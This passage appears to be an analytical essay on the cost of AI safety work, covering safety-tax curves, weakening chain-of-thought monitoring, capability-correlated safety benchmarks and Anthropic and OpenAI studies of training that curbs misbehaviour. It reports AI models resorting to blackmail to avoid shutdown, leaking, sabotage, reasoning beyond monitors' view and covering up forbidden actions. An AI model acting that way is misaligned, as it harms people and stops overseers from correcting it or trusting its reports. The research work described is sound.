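Suppose the quickest route to a dangerous transformative AI takes five years and the quickest route to a safe one takes eight, so the nearest gap is three years. Developers may not find the quickest routes, so suppose there is an 80% chance that they build a dangerous system, which takes six years on average, and a 20% chance that they build a safe one, which takes ten. The overall average is 6.8 years, which is 3.2 years less than the average for a safe system, so the expected gap is 3.2 years. Suppose also that developers spend $100 million a year on alignment training that makes chatbots better at following instructions, and that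 it brings in an extra $150 million. The usefulness cost is then negative, but the quickest route to dangerous AI is still three years shorter than the quickest route to safe AI.

AE Studio agreed that improving AI through alignment research doesn't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI, but replied that its ideal technique would draw developers away from other ways of gaining the same capabilities and towards safe transformative AI. In the example, such a technique would have to shorten the safe route by at least three years without shortening the dangerous one. The $150 million from chatbots is no evidence that any current method does this.

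### How the tax could rise and fall

The investment needed to keep AI safe may also change as AI becomes more capable. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) suggests working out how much people must have invested in safety by the time a technology reaches each level of capability in order to avert the danger.

Some problems need to be solved only once. After builders learned to use fire-resistant materials, they could use the same materials in much larger buildings. Others are ongoing. In computer security, for example, each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new openings. Most problems are a mixture. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they still make every message slightly less efficient to send.

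Cotton-Barratt measures capability and safety by the total invested in each, and the safety tax is the ratio of safety investment to capability investment. Suppose developers who have invested $100 billion in capabilities need $1 billion of safety work, a tax of 1%. At $1 trillion they need $500 billion (50%), and at $20 trillion they need $1 trillion (5%). Developers willing to pay 10% would be safe at $100 billion and at $20 trillion, but not at $1 trillion. Someone who watched them only at $100 billion would see them adopt every safety method they needed, and might wrongly expect that to continue.

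We might expect the need for safety work to peak partway through a technology's development. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only routine precautions because researchers have already worked out how to make it safe. In between, developers have to do that research as well as take precautions. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of the peak most affects whether developers can agree to do the necessary work, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives and how long it lasts. After a large jump in capability, almost all new work might have to be on safety for a while. The amount of safety work needed in the long run matters too, because competition will eventually put pressure on developers to cut any safety work they have to keep doing.

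Safety is also a matter of degree, so each level of risk that people will tolerate has its own curve. These curves are usually close together for a well-understood technology, but they may be far apart for AI because we don't know how hard the problem is. A 10% tax might leave a 1% or a 40% chance of disaster.

In a follow-up, *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt argues that the tax will probably peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning. An AI only about as capable as people would find it hard to build its own power base or to run a leading AI lab in secret. By the time AI is far more capable than people, its predecessors should have worked out much of the theory and practice of aligning it. In the middle period, AI may raise the tax by speeding up capabilities research much more than safety research,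 because progress in capabilities is easier to measure.

Cotton-Barratt is "not super confident" about this. One reader, Will Aldred, doubted that AI would be good at philosophy by default. If it isn't, the tax might not fall later. Cotton-Barratt replied that aligning stronger systems mostly requires good reasoning about factual questions that are hard to test, such as whether people would come to regret what an AI did. Developers could train that skill on simpler questions whose answers they already know.

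If Cotton-Barratt is right, current methods come from the low part of the curve. They may be good enough for today's models, but we can't tell from them how much safety will cost at the peak, or whether anyone will pay for it.

### Methods that stop working

Leike expected that developers would need different techniques for more capable models. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he also considers how much this would matter if AI did the alignment research. Each new generation of models might need a fixed amount of new research. In Leike's example, this research costs 1% as much as developing the new model before any tax. If the performance tax rose to 10,000% in a later generation, the research would cost 101% as much as developing the model. Alternatively, researchers might find one solution that works however capable models become. The tax would then matter much less, as long as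 people could raise enough money to find the solution in time.

One cheap method, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, may already be getting weaker. It costs little because many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer anyway. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers increasingly worry that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

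Anthropic has responded by putting more work into methods that inspect a model's internal activations directly. Some of these, like the probes in its classifiers, take little compute to run, so replacing a failing method doesn't always require more compute. But Lindsey's team has also moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how models work, towards research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because models are misbehaving now and someone has to find out why. If the hardest problems are more than 18 months away, fewer people are now working on them.

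Cheap methods that all depend on human judgement could also fail at about the same time. *Returning to ARC* says that even people who are optimistic about monitoring and control typically expect them to break down once a person can't recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. Nobody knows when this will happen, but it could plausibly happen to every such method before AI is broadly better than people.

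### Do safety tests measure capability?

If safety tests mostly measure capability, any method that makes the product more capable will seem to make it safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how common such tests are. They define safetywashing as presenting capability improvements as safety advances.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They combined these into one capability score for each model, giving more weight to the tests that best distinguished the models. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. Identical rankings score 100% and reversed rankings score −100%. With four models, rankings that differ only in the order of the bottom two score 80%.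 A repeat of the analysis with 27 untuned base models gave broadly similar results.

The table shows some of the correlations for chat models. The researchers adjusted the scores so that higher always means safer.

| What the test rewards | Name | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
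| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Good conversation, as judged by another model | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers that users prefer to a rival's | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Treating people equally regardless of age, gender and race | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safety training | Human jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding ethical violations in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −53.0% |
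| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The general capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so several of these safety tests were at least as closely tied to capability as an ordinary capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that this was true of around half the safety tests they examined. A developer could improve its scores on those tests just by training a larger model.

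Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench are the most relevant tests for judging RLHF, because they reward the kind of answers that RLHF trains a model to give. RLHF would therefore raise a model's scores on these tests of "alignment" even if it made the model no less likely to do something catastrophic. On the tests that correlated negatively with capability, more capable models were more likely to flatter users and knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

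Some developers have used the wrong kind of test even when its creators warned them. One test of social bias uses ambiguous questions to reveal bias and, for comparison, includes questions whose answers are stated in the text. Scores on these easier questions had a correlation of 76.8% with capability. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported these scores as a measure of safety, even though the test's creators had made the questions' purpose clear.

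A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety test is useless. More capable models may be safer in some respects, since a model that knows more medicine will probably give less dangerous medical advice. Developers also tend to do more safety training on their newer models, which are usually more capable. A reader raised this objection to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an internet forum summary of the study. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on which models they chose and might not last, but saw them as a starting point for working out which problems will remain as models improve.

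The researchers therefore argue that safety researchers should work on problems that don't shrink as models become more capable, because developers will reduce the rest anyway. They also want training methods that make as many kinds of safety as possible improve with capability. This is close to AE Studio's ideal of safety methods that developers would lose too much by leaving out.

Comparing a model before and after training avoids much of the problem, because the training may hardly change its general ability. Ren and colleagues think this convention is unreliable, because researchers tend to ignore it once a test becomes popular. Incompetence can also look like safety on a test as easily as competence can. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests should measure a model's potential to cause harm. By that standard,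 GPT-5 may be less safe than GPT-2, which is too weak to help design a weapon.

### What newer tests measure

The models in *Safetywashing* were mostly chatbots, and developers now also sell agents that take actions for their users. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent safety tests and several other measures. More capable models, as judged by two knowledge tests, were better at completing customer service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60 (60% in the table's units). They were no better at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation there was −0.44 among 21 models, so the more capable models tended to behave worse, but it was only −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40.

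This makes it less likely that capability explains high scores on the newer tests. Models with similar capability also differed in safety depending on who developed them. In the fictional scenarios, Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, compared with 1% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The study can't show why, but differences in safety training are one obvious possibility.

The newer tests have other faults. In one, a model reads records of an agent's actions and classifies each as safe or unsafe. The main score combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record, be right 52.7% of the time, and score 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models tested.

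Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, had the best score, perhaps partly because it was less able to complete the tasks. Wang and colleagues also found that the main tests ranked the same 18 models in quite different orders, so a developer could look more or less careful depending on which test it published.

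### Which cheap training carries over?

A good score on one test is more convincing if the model also behaves well in situations unlike those in its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes research on this at Anthropic, done after Claude Opus 4 and other models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios, for example to avoid being shut down.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training and tested whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it did.

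| Extra training | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

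In the advice data, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, whereas in the test the AI itself had to decide what to do. Training on the advice still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit of its behaviour, while training on test-like examples did not improve results there.

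Anthropic had seen the same thing in a product. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios brought its blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it can hide a problem without fixing it, a worry that critics also had about RLHF.

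The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%. Three million tokens is very little training text, but finding text that worked took a lot of research.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The method resembles Geodesic's, which added documents about well-behaved AI systems and had greatly reduced bad choices on written questions.

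OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging test of Geodesic's documents. OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, a second on the same number about AI systems behaving badly, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code. On written questions like those in the documents, the first copy did best and the second did worst. In more realistic conversations, the first two usually did about equally well, and at least as well as the third. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three did not differ significantly on average.

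OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment at all may have helped more than reading about good behaviour. Its results partly agreed with Anthropic's on a blackmail test adapted from the same earlier research, where the copy that had read about good behaviour did best. Differences in later training may also explain some of the disagreement. OpenAI deliberately gave its models no safety training after the documents, whereas Anthropic found that documents and later safety training worked well together. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that two models could learn different values from identical alignment training if they had first read different documents about how they should behave. The documents may mainly affect what a model learns from its later training.

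Lindsey gave a gloomier overall assessment in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, and none of these models resorted to blackmail in its tests. Unless all the incidents involving Claude came from older models, at least one model with a perfect score on the blackmail test seriously misbehaved elsewhere.

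The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training generalised and another didn't, and acknowledged that their tests could have missed dangerous behaviour. They also ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models. Cheap training can evidently do more than teach a model to pass one test, but a developer has to test the model on something unfamiliar to find out whether it has.

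### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares cheap methods with expensive ones. Even the 85 million tokens of test-like examples were a small addition to Claude's training. Among similar affordable methods, the easier one has sometimes worked better. Advice worked better than a much larger set of examples, Geodesic got better results by adding text than by removing it, and testers found the fewest serious weaknesses in Anthropic's cheapest classifier design. These cases hint at a negative ρ, but researchers chose to develop all of these methods partly because they were practical. We can therefore infer little from these results about debate, weight-sparse models or other methods that developers find too expensive.

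A direct study would start with a list of safety methods, including many that no developer uses. Researchers would apply each one to a copy of the same model and record the computing and staff time it required, and the delay and mistaken refusals it caused. They would use similar resources to make another copy better at ordinary tasks. If that copy also scored as safer, the safety tests would be measuring capability.

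People who had not developed any of the methods would write the tests and keep them secret until the end. Some methods change the model and others monitor it, so the tests would have to measure something that applies to both, such as the share of attempted harmful actions that succeed. The correlation between cost and this measure of protection would estimate ρ.

The study would need about 29 methods to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 by the usual statistical standard, and about 85 to detect one of 0.3. A smaller sample could mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests in their first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 once they had tested 18 models.

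Testing 85 methods on a leading company's best model would be extremely expensive, and the most expensive methods might be affordable only on very small models. Results from small models can mislead. For example, Anthropic's early alignment training made small models less capable but large ones more capable. Researchers could repeat the study at several model sizes to see whether each method's benefit grew or shrank with size. That would give some warning of which methods might fail later, but no experiment on today's models can show how well a method would work at the peak that Cotton-Barratt expects.
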